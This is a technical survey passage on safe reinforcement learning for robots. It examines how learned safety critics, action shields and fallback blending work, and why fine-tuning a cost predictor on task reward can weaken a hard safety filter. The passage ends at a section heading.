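*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) builds a projection on a learned predictor. The system is a simulated four-legged robot. A misstep may make it fall several steps later, so the safety critic h_φ predicts whether the robot will stay up for the next H steps. h_φ has the opposite sign to c_φ, so higher values are safer.

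Ju and colleagues train the critic on labelled simulation runs. A state counts as safe if no fall follows within H steps. Unsafe examples get less weight the further off the fall is, because the link between state and fall is less certain. Since falls become rare as the policy improves, they keep unsafe examples in a separate store and draw a fixed share of each training batch from it. Further loss terms encourage the critic's output to vary smoothly and to change consistently from one step to the next. They train several critics and combine their predictions, giving more weight to the most pessimistic ones.

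The shield makes the smallest change to the proposal that satisfies a condition borrowed from control barrier functions, a tool for keeping a system inside a safe set:

h(x_{t+1}) − h(x_t) + η · (h(x_t) − γ_c) ≥ 0

Here x_t is the critic's input at step t, γ_c is a safety margin, and η sets how fast the safety value may fall. With γ_c = 0.5, η = 0.2 and a current value of 2.0, the next value must be at least 1.7. If the current value is 0.5, it cannot fall at all. The robot therefore slows its approach to danger, whereas an accept-or-reject filter would do nothing until the safety value reached the threshold.

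The shield predicts the next value using either a state critic combined with a model of the next state or a critic that takes the action as an input. Either way there is only one constraint, so the correction has a closed form and the robot does not need to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Because the shield is differentiable, Ju and colleagues can use it while training the policy with PPO. They add an anticipation loss that teaches the policy to need fewer corrections, which plays a similar role to the penalties above.

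They report competitive returns and fewer catastrophic failures under action noise, pushes and changes of terrain than with PPO trained on randomised conditions or PPO with a shield built on a neural barrier function. Longer horizons caught more of the delayed failures but made the critic harder to train and sometimes too cautious in unfamiliar conditions.

The barrier condition constrains the critic's value, so it protects the robot only as far as the critic is right. The shield also has a slack variable, scaled by the disagreement among the critics, that allows violations of the condition. This gives weaker assurance than projection onto a verified set. However, the critic's training loss contains no task reward. A task loss could also reach the critic through this shield if an engineer allowed its gradient through, because the corrected action depends on φ.

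### Blending the policy with the fallback

Cao and colleagues replace the switch between policy and fallback with a weighted average. Their method, AutoSafe, executes:

ã = (1 − λ)·a + λ·a_fallback

The weight λ depends on a normalised safety margin m, which is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary:

λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1)/(e^p − 1)

λ rises from 0 to 1 as the system approaches the boundary, and a larger sharpness p makes it rise later. Halfway to the boundary, at m = 0.5, λ is 0.38 for p = 1 and practically zero for p = 25. At m = 0.1, it is 0.85 for p = 1 and 0.08 for p = 25. A small network, trained together with the policy, learns a value of p between 1 and 25.

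The policy's gradient is (1 − λ)·∂a/∂θ, so it shrinks gradually near the boundary instead of dropping to zero at a threshold. Exploration shrinks too; for Gaussian proposals, the standard deviation is also multiplied by 1 − λ. Unlike the relaxed filters discussed earlier, AutoSafe executes the same kind of blend in training and in deployment, so it does not train on decisions that never occur.

Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with a hard switch that used the same monitor and the same fallback controller:

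| | AutoSafe return | AutoSafe violations | Hard-switch return | Hard-switch violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 477.7 | 0 | 384.5 | 0 |
| Blood glucose | −131.2 | 0 | −124.0 | 0 |
| Quadrotor | 740.8 | 0 | 17.5 | 50.0 |
| Quadruped | 2,015 | 0 | 1,881 | 0.2 |

The difference was large only on the quadrotor. On glucose control the hard switch did slightly better, and on the quadruped the difference was small compared with the standard deviation of 758 across AutoSafe's five runs.

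A separate cart-pole experiment suggests why hard switching can fail. The fallback steered the cart to position 0, while the task required it to hold a position of 0, 0.1 or 0.2 metres. Both hard switching and AutoSafe learned when the goals agreed. When the goals conflicted, the hard switch kept intervening at a rate that stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, and the critic's error grew quickly, while AutoSafe's fallback weight kept falling. AutoSafe also ran on a physical cart-pole, with the policy on a small onboard computer making 50 decisions per second.

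Blending usually produces an action that is neither the proposal nor the fallback, so the fallback's safety certificate, which covers only the fallback acting alone, does not apply. An average of two safe actions can be unsafe. For example, a car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but steering halfway between the two leads straight into it. Cao and colleagues derive a bound on the probability of an unsafe blend, but they assume that the safety margin changes linearly between the two actions. The formula they use for λ has a similar form to that result but does not estimate the quantities in it.

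AutoSafe therefore keeps a hard trigger. When the monitor detects an imminent violation, λ becomes 1 and the fallback takes over completely, regardless of p. This override matters because p is trained on task return, and in the cart-pole experiments p rose as the conflict between task and fallback grew, which delayed the intervention. AdaLam, an earlier blending method without a strict safety rule, averaged about 47,000 violations on the quadrotor and 961 on the quadruped in the same comparison, although it also differs from AutoSafe in other ways.

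Even with the trigger, the zero violation counts in the table depend on handing control to the fallback early. For the quadrotor and the quadruped, they come from a setting that reserves half of the safety margin. With no reserve, AutoSafe averaged one violation on each robot, and the quadruped's return rose to 3,485. On the quadrotor, the hard switch violated constraints in both settings, so the fallback's certificate, which was computed from a linear model, did not fully protect the simulated robot. A learned fallback would have no such certificate.

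### A case for leaving the filter undifferentiated

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a hard filter need not harm learning, even when no gradient passes through it. If a suitable filter is part of the environment, the best policy found by training performs as well as the best safe policy of any kind.

Their argument starts from the largest set of states from which the system can avoid failure forever. An action is safe if every state that could follow it is still in this set. A perfect filter meets two conditions:

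1. Whatever the proposal, the executed action is safe.
2. If the proposal is safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Under such a filter, training never causes a failure, however bad the policy. Any algorithm guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place. A policy within ε of the best return in the filtered environment is also within ε of the best safe return in the original environment, provided it runs with the same filter. This is because the filter never changes the actions of the best safe policy, so training could find it, and the filter blocks everything unsafe.

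The remaining assumptions are that training starts in the safe set, rewards are bounded, and neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, Oh and colleagues saw no violations during training, and final returns matched or exceeded those of unfiltered policies.

The theorem is consistent with the evidence on aliasing. It describes where training ends if the algorithm converges to the optimum, while aliasing affects whether and how fast the algorithm gets there. A neural network trained with TD3 has no general guarantee of reaching the optimum, and in the two-dimensional example exact gradient steps stop short of it. AutoSafe's advantage on the quadrotor is also consistent with the theorem, because the hard switch in that test allowed violations, so it was not a perfect filter, and its training was finite.

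A learned cost predictor may not meet all of the conditions, even approximately. False rejections break the second one. How much they reduce reward depends on which actions the filter rejects. Suppose the filter never passes an unsafe action, and in every state it accepts at least one action whose long-run value is within ε of the best safe action's. Then, by a standard argument, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for rewards. The filter can reject thousands of useless safe actions without reducing reward. But small losses add up. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 0.1 per decision can total 10.

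The convergence result assumes a fixed filter, so it no longer applies if the predictor keeps learning while the policy trains. An engineer can keep the filter fixed for long stretches by updating the predictor only between them. After each update, data recorded under the old filter needs careful handling, because the same proposal may now lead to a different executed action.

False acceptances do more damage because they break the first condition, which safety during training depends on. Learned filters can be far from meeting it, as CrossSafe's collision rate showed. An unsafe action that the filter accepts is available in the filtered environment, and the optimal policy takes it if the reward is high enough. Suppose a shortcut saves a robot ten seconds and has a true collision probability of 0.6, but the predictor estimates 0.05, which is below the filter's threshold of 0.10. If the reward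 doesn't penalize collisions, a weak learner may never find the shortcut, but a better one will use it whenever it can. The filter's error rate can therefore be low on an early policy's proposals and rise as training continues, even though φ has not changed.

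## How can fine-tuning on task reward undo what the filter guarantees?

A fixed filter can fail more often when the policy behind it changes, and end-to-end fine-tuning changes the filter as well. The filter's guarantees depend on conditions, several of which concern the predictor's parameters φ. An update to φ can therefore end a guarantee even though the filter appears to work as before, comparing the predicted cost with d and running the fallback when the cost is too high.

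### What a filter can guarantee

The most direct guarantee limits the true cost of each accepted action. Suppose the predictor never understates the true cost by more than ε. The filter accepts an action only if its predicted cost is at most the threshold d, so the true cost is at most d + ε. With d = 0.10 and ε = 0.03, no accepted action has a true cost above 0.13, and an engineer who needs a limit of 0.10 can set the threshold at 0.07. Overestimates do not affect this guarantee, although they make the filter stricter than necessary. But ε has to hold for every state and action the robot may meet, and tests on a finite sample cannot establish the largest error of a neural network.

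The guarantee also covers only the quantity that the predictor estimates. Many safety critics estimate a discounted failure probability, which gives less weight to later failures. With γ = 0.9, a failure that will certainly happen 22 steps from now has a discounted probability of 0.9²² ≈ 0.098. A filter with threshold d = 0.10 would accept an action after which nothing can prevent that failure, even if its critic were perfectly accurate.

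A statistical guarantee limits how often the filter errs. If an engineer checks 3,000 randomly chosen accepted actions and finds no false acceptance, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.1% of accepted actions are false acceptances. This holds for the φ and d under test, and for states and proposals drawn in the same way as the sample. Conformal calibration sets the threshold on held-out data so that an error rate stays below a target. It similarly requires that the predictor be fixed beforehand and that new data be exchangeable with the held-out data, meaning that their order carries no information. After an update to φ, the robot uses a different filter from the one the engineer tested with the 3,000 checks.

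A verified guarantee comes from a proof about one particular function. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, give the condition for a control barrier function B. In every state s there must be an action a that satisfies

B(f(s,a)) ≥ α·B(s), with α between 0 and 1

Here f(s,a) is the next state, and B must not be positive in any failure state. From any state with positive B, the system can then keep B positive and avoid failure forever. For example, a car whose brakes slow it by 2 m/s² needs v²/4 metres to stop from speed v. If x is its distance to a wall, B = x − v²/4 satisfies the condition. If an update adds 0.5 to B, a car 3.6 metres from the wall at 4 m/s gets a value of 0.1, so the filter treats it as safe even though it needs 4 metres to stop.

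The proof also assumes certain operating conditions. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) points out that a filter keeps acting outside the conditions it was designed for, but its results are no longer guaranteed.

Some proofs cover more than one setting of the parameters. *SafeAdapt* (2026) certifies a set of policy parameters as safe for one task, fine-tunes the policy on another task, and moves the parameters back into the set after each update. The certificate applies only to the first task, and the set may contain no policy that can complete the second. The method certifies policies in small discrete problems, so a neural cost predictor would need its own certificate.

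### The assumptions behind two safety critics

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy their method produces while learning a new task keeps its discounted failure probability within the permitted limit. The proof assumes that:

- the critic gives the true failure probability for every state and action it has experienced;
- the pre-training data cover the states and actions of the new task;
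- every safe state has an action that can lead to another safe state;
- any action that can lead directly to failure does so with at least a minimum probability.

The paper states that it makes these assumptions for the analysis but not in the experiments. In simulation, a four-legged robot that had learned to move at 0.3 m/s fell about 5% of the time while learning to move at 0.4 m/s. Without the critic, it fell about three times as often. In a navigation task with two lava pits, the fall rate was about 1%. The critic clearly helped, but the theorem does not guarantee these measured fall rates.

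The published fine-tuning algorithm in that work updates the policy and two weights in its objective, but leaves the critic unchanged. If task reward also updated the critic, the critic would no longer be trained for the accuracy that the proof assumes.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues deliberately train their critic to overestimate risk, and they prove a bound that depends on how much it does so. In slightly changed notation, the failure probability after each policy update is, with high probability, at most:

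χ + ζ − M/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)·γ·e/(1 − γ)²

χ is the permitted failure rate, ζ is the sampling error and δ limits how far one update can change the policy. M and e concern the advantage, which is an action's failure probability relative to the policy's average in the same state. M is the average amount by which the critic overstates the advantage, and e is the largest average advantage of the new policy in any state.

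Whether the bound is useful can depend on the M term. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term equals 1,400·e, so even e = 0.001 adds 1.4 to a bound on a probability. An overestimate of M = 0.014 would cancel this. Fine-tuning on reward would tend to reduce M, because it lowers the predicted cost of high-reward actions that the policy favours. If M fell to −0.01, its term would add 1 to the bound.

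Bharadhwaj and colleagues still saw quite a few failures in their experiments when they set the permitted failure rate to zero. They attribute these mainly to the neural critic's errors early in training, which the theory does not account for precisely. They also note that an agent has to fail a few times if it learns about danger only from a failure signal.

### How reward moves the boundary

The boundary formula shows that following the reward gradient lowers the predicted cost of borderline actions that yield more reward than the fallback, whatever their true cost. Many fallbacks yield little task reward. For example, a robot that brakes to a halt makes no progress, so almost any action yields more reward than stopping, and the gradient pushes most of the acceptance boundary outwards.

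Lowering a predicted cost sometimes corrects a false rejection, as when an action has a true cost of 0.07 and a predicted cost just above d = 0.10. But an action with a true cost of 0.25 and the same predicted cost contributes just as much to the gradient if it has the same gain and depends on φ in the same way.

In the running example, accepting an action with true cost u gains u², the predictor outputs u − φ, and the threshold is 0.5. Taking 0.5 as the limit on true cost too, the filter behaves as follows:

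| φ | Highest true cost accepted | Average gain | False acceptances among accepted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.042 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.072 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.114 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.333 | 50% |

At φ = 0.1, one in six accepted actions is a false acceptance, but the average gain is 73% higher than at φ = 0. An engineer who watches only the return sees steady improvement. With a learning rate of 0.01, exact gradient ascent takes 34 updates to reach φ = 0.1 and 101 before the filter accepts every action. φ rises faster as training continues because each newly accepted action has a larger gain than the one before.

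The drift can occur even when gains do not rise with true cost. If every accepted action gained 0.2, the gradient would be a constant 0.2, and the filter would accept everything after 250 updates.

These calculations follow from the boundary formula and a simple example. Apparently no one has published an experiment that fine-tunes a cost predictor through its own hard filter, so the speed of the drift in a real system is unknown.

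### How large a penalty would have to be

An obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty λ for each false acceptance. In the running example, a share φ of all proposals are false acceptances when φ is between 0 and 0.5, so the objective becomes:

J(φ) = (0.5 + φ)³/3 − λφ

With λ = 0.5, the exact predictor scores 0.042 and a predictor that accepts everything scores 0.333 − 0.25 = 0.083, so accepting everything is still best. The two scores are equal when 1/3 − λ/2 = 1/24, which gives λ = 7/12, or about 0.583. The penalty must exceed this value for the exact predictor to be best. No predictor between these two can be best, because the curve bends upwards and its maximum is always at one end.

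Gradient ascent may still end at the worse solution. With λ = 0.5, accepting slightly more actions lowers the objective until φ reaches 0.207 and raises it beyond that. Training therefore leaves an exact predictor unchanged, but a predictor that starts out understating every cost by 0.25 ends up accepting every action. To prevent this from any starting point, λ must be at least 1, the largest gain available.

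The figure of 0.583 also depends on the predictor having a single parameter, which shifts all predictions together. A neural network can lower some predictions and leave others alone. With λ = 0.6, a fully flexible predictor does best by accepting all the safe actions and every action whose gain exceeds 0.6, which means a true cost above 0.775. Those high-cost actions are the most dangerous, and they would make up 31% of the actions accepted. Exact gradient steps from a good predictor would not reach this solution, because the high-cost actions lie far from the boundary, but random decisions or a wide relaxation might.

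Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that, in deterministic systems, any penalty for failure above some finite threshold makes the optimal controller avoid failure whenever possible. That controller is also optimal for the original task with the safety constraint. They note that the threshold is often impossible to compute, and that a very large penalty can hinder exploration and cause numerical problems.

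The penalty for unsafe actions must be larger when failure comes later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) analyzes how large C must be for safe actions to have higher values than unsafe ones when an agent receives −C at every step after it enters an unsafe state. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an unsafe action leads to failure after H steps. In the worst case, the agent earns 1 per step until it fails, whereas a safe agent earns nothing. The safe action then has the higher value if C > γ^(−H) − 1. With γ = 0.99, this threshold is 0.11 for a failure 10 steps away and 1.73 for one 100 steps away. A penalty tuned on immediate collisions may therefore be too small for collisions that take many steps to occur.

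When outcomes are random, a penalty for failure no longer sets a fixed limit on risk, because the filter accepts more risk when the gain is larger. If each failure subtracts 10 from the reward, the reward-maximising filter accepts an action whenever its gain exceeds 10 times its failure probability. An action that gains 1 passes with a failure probability of up to 0.10, one that gains 3 at up to 0.30, and one that gains 0.2 only at up to 0.02. No single penalty reproduces a fixed threshold of 0.10 for all three. Raising the penalty enough to stop the most rewarding dangerous actions also blocks ordinary actions that carry a small risk.

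Some designs avoid this problem by not training the filter on task reward. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a safety critic, a backup policy and a network that corrects unsafe actions, all without the task reward. The reward updates only the task policy, and the filter stays fixed during each of these updates. In simulation, a humanoid robot with 29 joints had a 99.95% safety rate when walking near a protected region, and kept 97% of its unfiltered return.

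The FAITH filter still trades safety against the size of the correction, because its loss adds the squared size of the correction to a weighted penalty for predicted harm. Suppose the policy proposes x = 3, actions up to x = 1 are safe, and predicted harm is x − 1. With a weight of 2, the loss is lowest at x = 2, which is still unsafe. The weight must be at least 4 to bring the action back to 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore raise the weight during training. They use the same perfect-filter argument as Oh and colleagues, but state that it does not guarantee the safety of the deployed controller, because its filter is only an approximation.

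### Predictions that no longer measure cost

Task return depends on the predictor only through the set of actions that it accepts. Very different predictors can therefore have the same task loss. The table shows three that make identical decisions at d = 0.50, and what happens to each if an engineer later tightens the threshold to 0.48:

| Prediction for true cost u | Accepted at d = 0.50 | Accepted at d = 0.48 |
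|---|---|---|
| u | u ≤ 0.50 | u ≤ 0.48 |
| 0.5 + 10·(u − 0.5) | u ≤ 0.50 | u ≤ 0.498 |
| 0.49 if u ≤ 0.5, otherwise 0.51 | u ≤ 0.50 | None |

Engineers adjust the threshold to control how much risk a robot takes. In Srinivasan and colleagues' lava-pit task, the agent took the long way around both pits with a threshold of 0.05 and went between them with a threshold of 0.20. This adjustment works because their critic estimates failure probabilities. After fine-tuning on task return, the same adjustment could have almost no effect or stop the robot altogether, and a margin such as setting the threshold at d − ε would lose its meaning.

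A distorted scale also affects other parts of the system. A resampling filter that picks the action with the lowest predicted cost must rank the accepted actions correctly, but the accept-or-reject decision does not determine their ranking. If temporal-difference learning continues during fine-tuning, the distorted predictions enter the training targets for earlier states.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a related difference between reward and cost estimates. An inaccurate reward estimate can still improve a policy if it ranks actions correctly, but a cost estimate must also be accurate in absolute terms because the algorithm compares it with a fixed limit.

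Nakamura and colleagues had a similar problem with a loss that separates safe states from failed ones. The loss determines their safety score only up to a constant, so a score of zero may not mark the edge of the failure set. They fixed this by adding a term that uses safe and failure labels to set the score's sign. Task return contains no such labels, so it cannot restore a cost predictor's scale.

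### Costs observed only for accepted actions

An engineer might try to preserve the scale by mixing the task loss with ordinary regression on new cost data, but these data contain no rejected proposals because a robot observes an action's cost only if it executes the action. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised it for machine learning in 2017, and medical researchers had long studied a close relative, in which only some patients receive the test that confirms a diagnosis. Lending is another common example, since a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them.

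*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies repeated training when labels appear only for cases whose model score passes a threshold. The naive approach, training each new model only on the accepted cases, can fail for a filter.

Suppose a robot's true cost is v², where v is its speed as a fraction of the maximum, and the cost limit is 0.25. The correct filter accepts speeds up to 0.5. The predictor is a straight line. When it is fitted to data from all speeds, the filter accepts speeds up to 0.417, which is too strict but safe. When it is fitted only to speeds that the correct filter accepts, the line is too shallow, and the new filter accepts speeds up to 0.583. Refitting on the newly accepted data lowers the boundary to 0.526, and further rounds settle at 0.548. The true cost at that speed is 0.30, a fifth above the limit, and about 9% of accepted speeds are false acceptances.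 This error occurs without any reward in the loss, and adding reward would push the boundary further out.

The existing labels in this example are correct because the filter's decision depends only on information that the predictor also has, so the only problem is that the line has to extrapolate. Labels can be biased even within the accepted region if someone with more information also intervenes. For example, if a supervisor stops the robot whenever a child is nearby, and the predictor's input does not show the child, the recorded costs make the robot's actions look safer than they would be without the supervisor.

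*Don't Throw it Away!* (2022), a study of fair decision-making, reports an earlier finding that learning from such labels requires exploration, which means making some decisions at random. The loss must also correct for how often each kind of case was accepted, usually by weighting each case by one over its acceptance probability. With the randomised filter described earlier, at d = 0.10 and τ = 0.01, an accepted action with a predicted cost of 0.12 gets a weight of about 8, and one with a predicted cost of 0.20 gets about 22,000. Random acceptance therefore provides useful labels only close to the boundary, unless the engineer accepts dangerous actions far more often.

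### A policy that finds the predictor's errors

Prediction errors that are harmless on average become dangerous when actions are selected for low predicted cost. Suppose a filter considers ten actions, each with a true cost of 0.15, and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of the ten predictions is 0.073 on average, well below a threshold of 0.10. With a hundred actions, the average lowest prediction is 0.025. The selected action looks far safer than it is, even though the predictor is unbiased for every action.

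In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in constrained reinforcement learning, where a policy maximises reward subject to a limit on expected cost. They compared critics' cost estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy, using two standard algorithms in several environments. The estimates were consistently too low during training. They argue that high-reward actions that violate the constraint then look safe, so the policy selects them, and temporal-difference learning spreads the error to earlier states.

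Wu and colleagues found that SAC-Lag, another common algorithm that learns from data recorded under older policies, severely underestimated costs and satisfied constraints poorly. They reduced the underestimation by training several critics and using their average plus a multiple of their disagreement as the cost estimate. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, also name biased cost estimates as a cause of constraint violations.

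The critics in these experiments learned only from costs, so their errors caused violations even without reward in their loss. The algorithms used the critics to update the policy and had no accept-or-reject filter, so the experiments are indirect evidence about filters.

A policy can also propose actions unlike those in the predictor's training data. Nakamura and colleagues trained one critic only on the behaviour of a cautious safety policy and another on a mixture that included task-oriented behaviour. They then used each critic to filter the actions of a robot arm as it tried to lift an open bag of sweets. With the first critic, the arm moved erratically and spilled sweets in 20% of trials. It spilled less often with the second.

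The same type of filter can have opposite effects on different policies. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, tested a learned filter without uncertainty estimates on two policies. It reduced failures from 41% to 30% for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but failures rose from 44% to 51% for one trained to imitate safe demonstrations. The increase is small, and this comparison alone does not show that unfamiliar actions caused it.

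Fine-tuning could amplify these errors if the policy trains at the same time. The highest-reward accepted actions are often close to the acceptance boundary, so a learning policy moves its proposals there. By the boundary formula, the predictor's gradient grows as predicted costs concentrate near d. If their spread narrowed to a tenth, the predictor would change ten times as fast with the same gains and learning rate, in the region where the policy now operates. This follows from the formula, but no experiment has tested it directly either.

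The fallback can fail for the same reason. A recovery policy that minimises predicted cost will head for states that look safe only because fine-tuning lowered their predicted cost.

### Errors in the gradient itself

So far, the predictor has followed the exact gradient of the return, but the estimators used in practice can move the boundary away from the point that maximizes the return. In the earlier example with a gain of 0.3 − u², about 9% of accepted actions are false acceptances at that optimum. The ReLU straight-through estimators stop at a point where 47% are false acceptances and the whole average gain is lost.

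Slope-based estimators, such as relaxed and straight-through gradients, miss abrupt drops in the return, so they can also miss the penalty meant to prevent false acceptances. Raising that penalty from 100 to 10,000 per collision would then leave the gradient unchanged.

The score-function estimator includes penalties for collisions, but only in the few batches that contain one. If one in a thousand accepted actions causes a collision, a batch with 100 accepted actions contains none about 90% of the time. Most updates therefore reflect only the gains from accepting actions. The few updates that include collisions offset this, so the gradient is still correct on average.

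Engineers often cap extreme returns or gradients to keep training stable, but this can remove the signal that would make the filter stricter. Suppose each accepted action gains 0.5, the fallback gains nothing, and one accepted action in 1,000 causes a collision, which subtracts 1,000. Accepting then loses 0.5 on average, so training should make the filter stricter. If the engineer caps each loss at 100, accepting appears to gain 0.4 on average, and training makes the filter looser.

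### When fine-tuning makes the filter stricter

Training on reward makes a filter stricter wherever a borderline action earns less reward than the fallback. With the earlier gain of 0.3 − u² and a predictor that understates every cost by 0.2, the filter accepts true costs up to 0.7, where accepting an action earns 0.19 less than the fallback. Exact gradient ascent raises the predictions until the filter accepts only costs up to 0.548, and false acceptances fall from 29% to 9% of all acceptances. If the gain were 0.2 − u², training would lower the limit to 0.447, and the filter would accept no unsafe actions but reject some safe ones.

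The limit of 0.5 affects neither result. Fine-tuning moves the boundary to where accepting and rejecting an action give the same return. That boundary is within the limit only if actions beyond the limit already have a lower return than the fallback. This is more likely when the fallback continues the task, as a slower but competent controller would, than when it stops, because fewer dangerous actions have a higher return than a fallback that continues.

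Ending the episode after a failure has a similar effect, because the robot loses all its future reward. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step, with γ = 0.99 and a long episode ahead. Its remaining return is about 100, so an action with a failure probability of 0.12 reduces the expected return by about 12. If the action gains only 2, fine-tuning makes the filter reject it. With five steps left, the same risk reduces the expected return by only about 0.6, and fine-tuning favours accepting the action. A predictor that can infer the remaining time would become less strict towards the end of each episode.

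If each step has a negative reward, an agent can benefit from ending the episode early. *ROSARL* (2023) gives an example with a short chain of states, in which an agent can enter an unsafe state to avoid the negative reward for waiting in another. With a penalty of 1 for entering the unsafe state, the optimal policy always enters it. The optimal policy takes the safe route only if the penalty exceeds 2.

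## What happens to constraint violations when predictors are trained on decision quality?

No published experiment appears to fine-tune a cost predictor through its own hard filter. The closest evidence on violations comes from decision-focused learning, which trains a predictor on the quality of the decisions made from its predictions. There, too, predictions can determine which options are allowed, and the decision jumps as the predictions change. Researchers in this field have counted how often the chosen option violates the true constraint.

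Two robotics studies examine related kinds of training. The first, *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026), fine-tunes the motion policies of humanoid robots while a safety filter is active. The policy receives information about the nearest constraint and is penalised when the filter corrects it. These additions reduced time in violation by 91% for one policy and 21% for another, compared with fine-tuning behind the filter without them. However, this method trains a policy rather than a cost predictor.

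*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) updates the filter's own network while learning the filter, not while learning the task. Only two of 18 camera-based filters had more violations when training also adjusted the pre-trained vision network. Some became too cautious, and on one driving task all but one type of filter completed the task less often. Fine-tuning a filter therefore does not necessarily make it more permissive, at least when the training signal concerns safety.

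### A knapsack with unknown weights

Decision-focused learning applies when a model predicts unknown quantities and a solver then finds the best plan for those predictions. The tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) and *PolyStepOR* (2026) both motivate it by the mismatch between prediction error and decision quality. The same mismatch affects filters near their threshold.

Suppose a knapsack holds 10 kg. Item A is worth 10 and weighs 6 kg, B is worth 8 and weighs 5 kg, and C is worth 5 and weighs 4 kg. The solver knows the values but has to rely on predicted weights:

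| Error in the predicted weights | Plan | True weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A and C | 10 kg | 15 |
| B 2 kg too heavy | A and C | 10 kg | 15 |
| C 1 kg too heavy | B and C | 9 kg | 13 |
| B 1 kg too light | A and B | 11 kg | 18 |

The last plan does not fit in the knapsack, but a loss based only on value would be lower for it than for the best plan that fits, so training would favour the prediction that caused the violation. A filter fine-tuned on task return alone has the same problem, with predicted cost in place of weight and the threshold d in place of capacity.

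Most work in the field avoids constraint violations by predicting only quantities in the objective, such as item values. The constraints are then known, and every plan satisfies them. When the predictions enter the constraints, the training loss must penalize violations.

### Charging for repairs

Silvestri, Berden and colleagues (2023), in *Score Function Gradient Estimation to Widen the Applicability of Decision-Focused Learning*, charge for violations by repairing the plan. Their loss is the post-hoc regret:

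post-hoc regret = value of the best plan − value of the repaired plan + penalty for the repair

In their first experiment, the solver can pack fractions of items. If the plan is too heavy, the repair scales all items down until they fit. The penalty is ρ times the value removed.

The size of ρ determines which prediction errors training penalizes less. If the items above are divisible, the best plan is all of A and four-fifths of B, worth 16.4. If the predicted weight of B is 1 kg too low, the solver packs all of A and B, and the repair scales them down to a plan worth 16.36. If the prediction is 1 kg too high, the solver packs only two-thirds of B, and the plan is worth 15.33. Without a penalty, the loss is 0.04 for predicting too low and 1.07 for predicting too high. With ρ = 1, the repair adds 1.64 to the loss for predicting too low, so predicting too high gives the smaller loss.

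Silvestri and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the predictions during training and use the score-function estimator described earlier. The model also learns how much noise to add. After training, the solver receives the mean prediction without noise. A filter could use the same method by adding noise to the predicted cost before comparing it with d.

They compared this method with ordinary regression and with IntOpt-C, a specialised method that differentiates through the solver. The knapsack had ten items with unknown values and weights, and each result averages ten random splits of the data:

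| | Regression | IntOpt-C | Score function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative post-hoc regret, ρ = 0 | 0.403 | 0.377 | 0.385 |
| Relative post-hoc regret, ρ = 1 | 0.501 | 0.460 | 0.467 |
| Relative post-hoc regret, ρ = 2 | 0.600 | 0.492 | 0.512 |
| Plans over capacity, ρ = 0 | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| Plans over capacity, ρ = 1 | 72% | 61% | 55% |
| Plans over capacity, ρ = 2 | 72% | 42% | 46% |
| Mean squared prediction error, ρ = 0 | 99 | 980,000 | 820,000 |
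| Mean squared prediction error, ρ = 1 | 99 | 380,000 | 790,000 |
| Mean squared prediction error, ρ = 2 | 99 | 350,000 | 1,300,000 |

Without a penalty, both decision-focused methods lowered regret slightly, but every plan exceeded the capacity. With a penalty, they exceeded it less often than regression did, although the share of plans over capacity varied considerably between splits. The plans that stayed within capacity became more cautious, and their regret was 0.107 with regression but 0.237 with score-function training at ρ = 2.

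Prediction error rose by a factor of about 8,000 to 13,000 with score-function training. Some of this increase may be harmless, because multiplying all predicted values by the same number does not change the plan. But scaling the predicted weights can change it, because the solver compares them with a fixed limit, as a filter does with predicted costs.

The penalty had a clearer effect on a second problem, which was to choose the cheapest collection of sets that covers ten items as often as required, much as a hospital might choose shift patterns that put enough nurses on every ward. The model predicted how often each item had to be covered. With regression, 96% to 98% of plans failed to meet every requirement. With score-function training, 94% failed at ρ = 1, 65% at ρ = 5 and 54% at ρ = 10. The plans that met every requirement at ρ = 10 cost about 130% more than the best plan, compared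 with 3% more for regression.

A third problem, a knapsack with 50 indivisible items and unknown weights, seems to contradict this. At ρ = 20, score-function training cut regret from 0.615 to 0.212, but the share of plans that needed repair rose from 93% to 99%. The repair could also add items when there was spare capacity, so some of the repaired plans may have been within capacity already. The plans that needed no repair under regression had a regret of only 0.001, which supports this reading because plans with much unused space would have had higher regret.

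For safety filters, the main lesson is that the penalty for violations can determine whether training increases or reduces them. The repair step has no counterpart, because a robot cannot scale back an action after a collision, but an engineer can still penalize collisions in simulation. The starting point also differs, because these experiments used linear models that were deliberately too simple for the data. With regression, 72% of the plans already broke the limit, whereas a filter that rarely errs has much less room to improve and more room to get worse.

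### Separate losses for violations and missed opportunities

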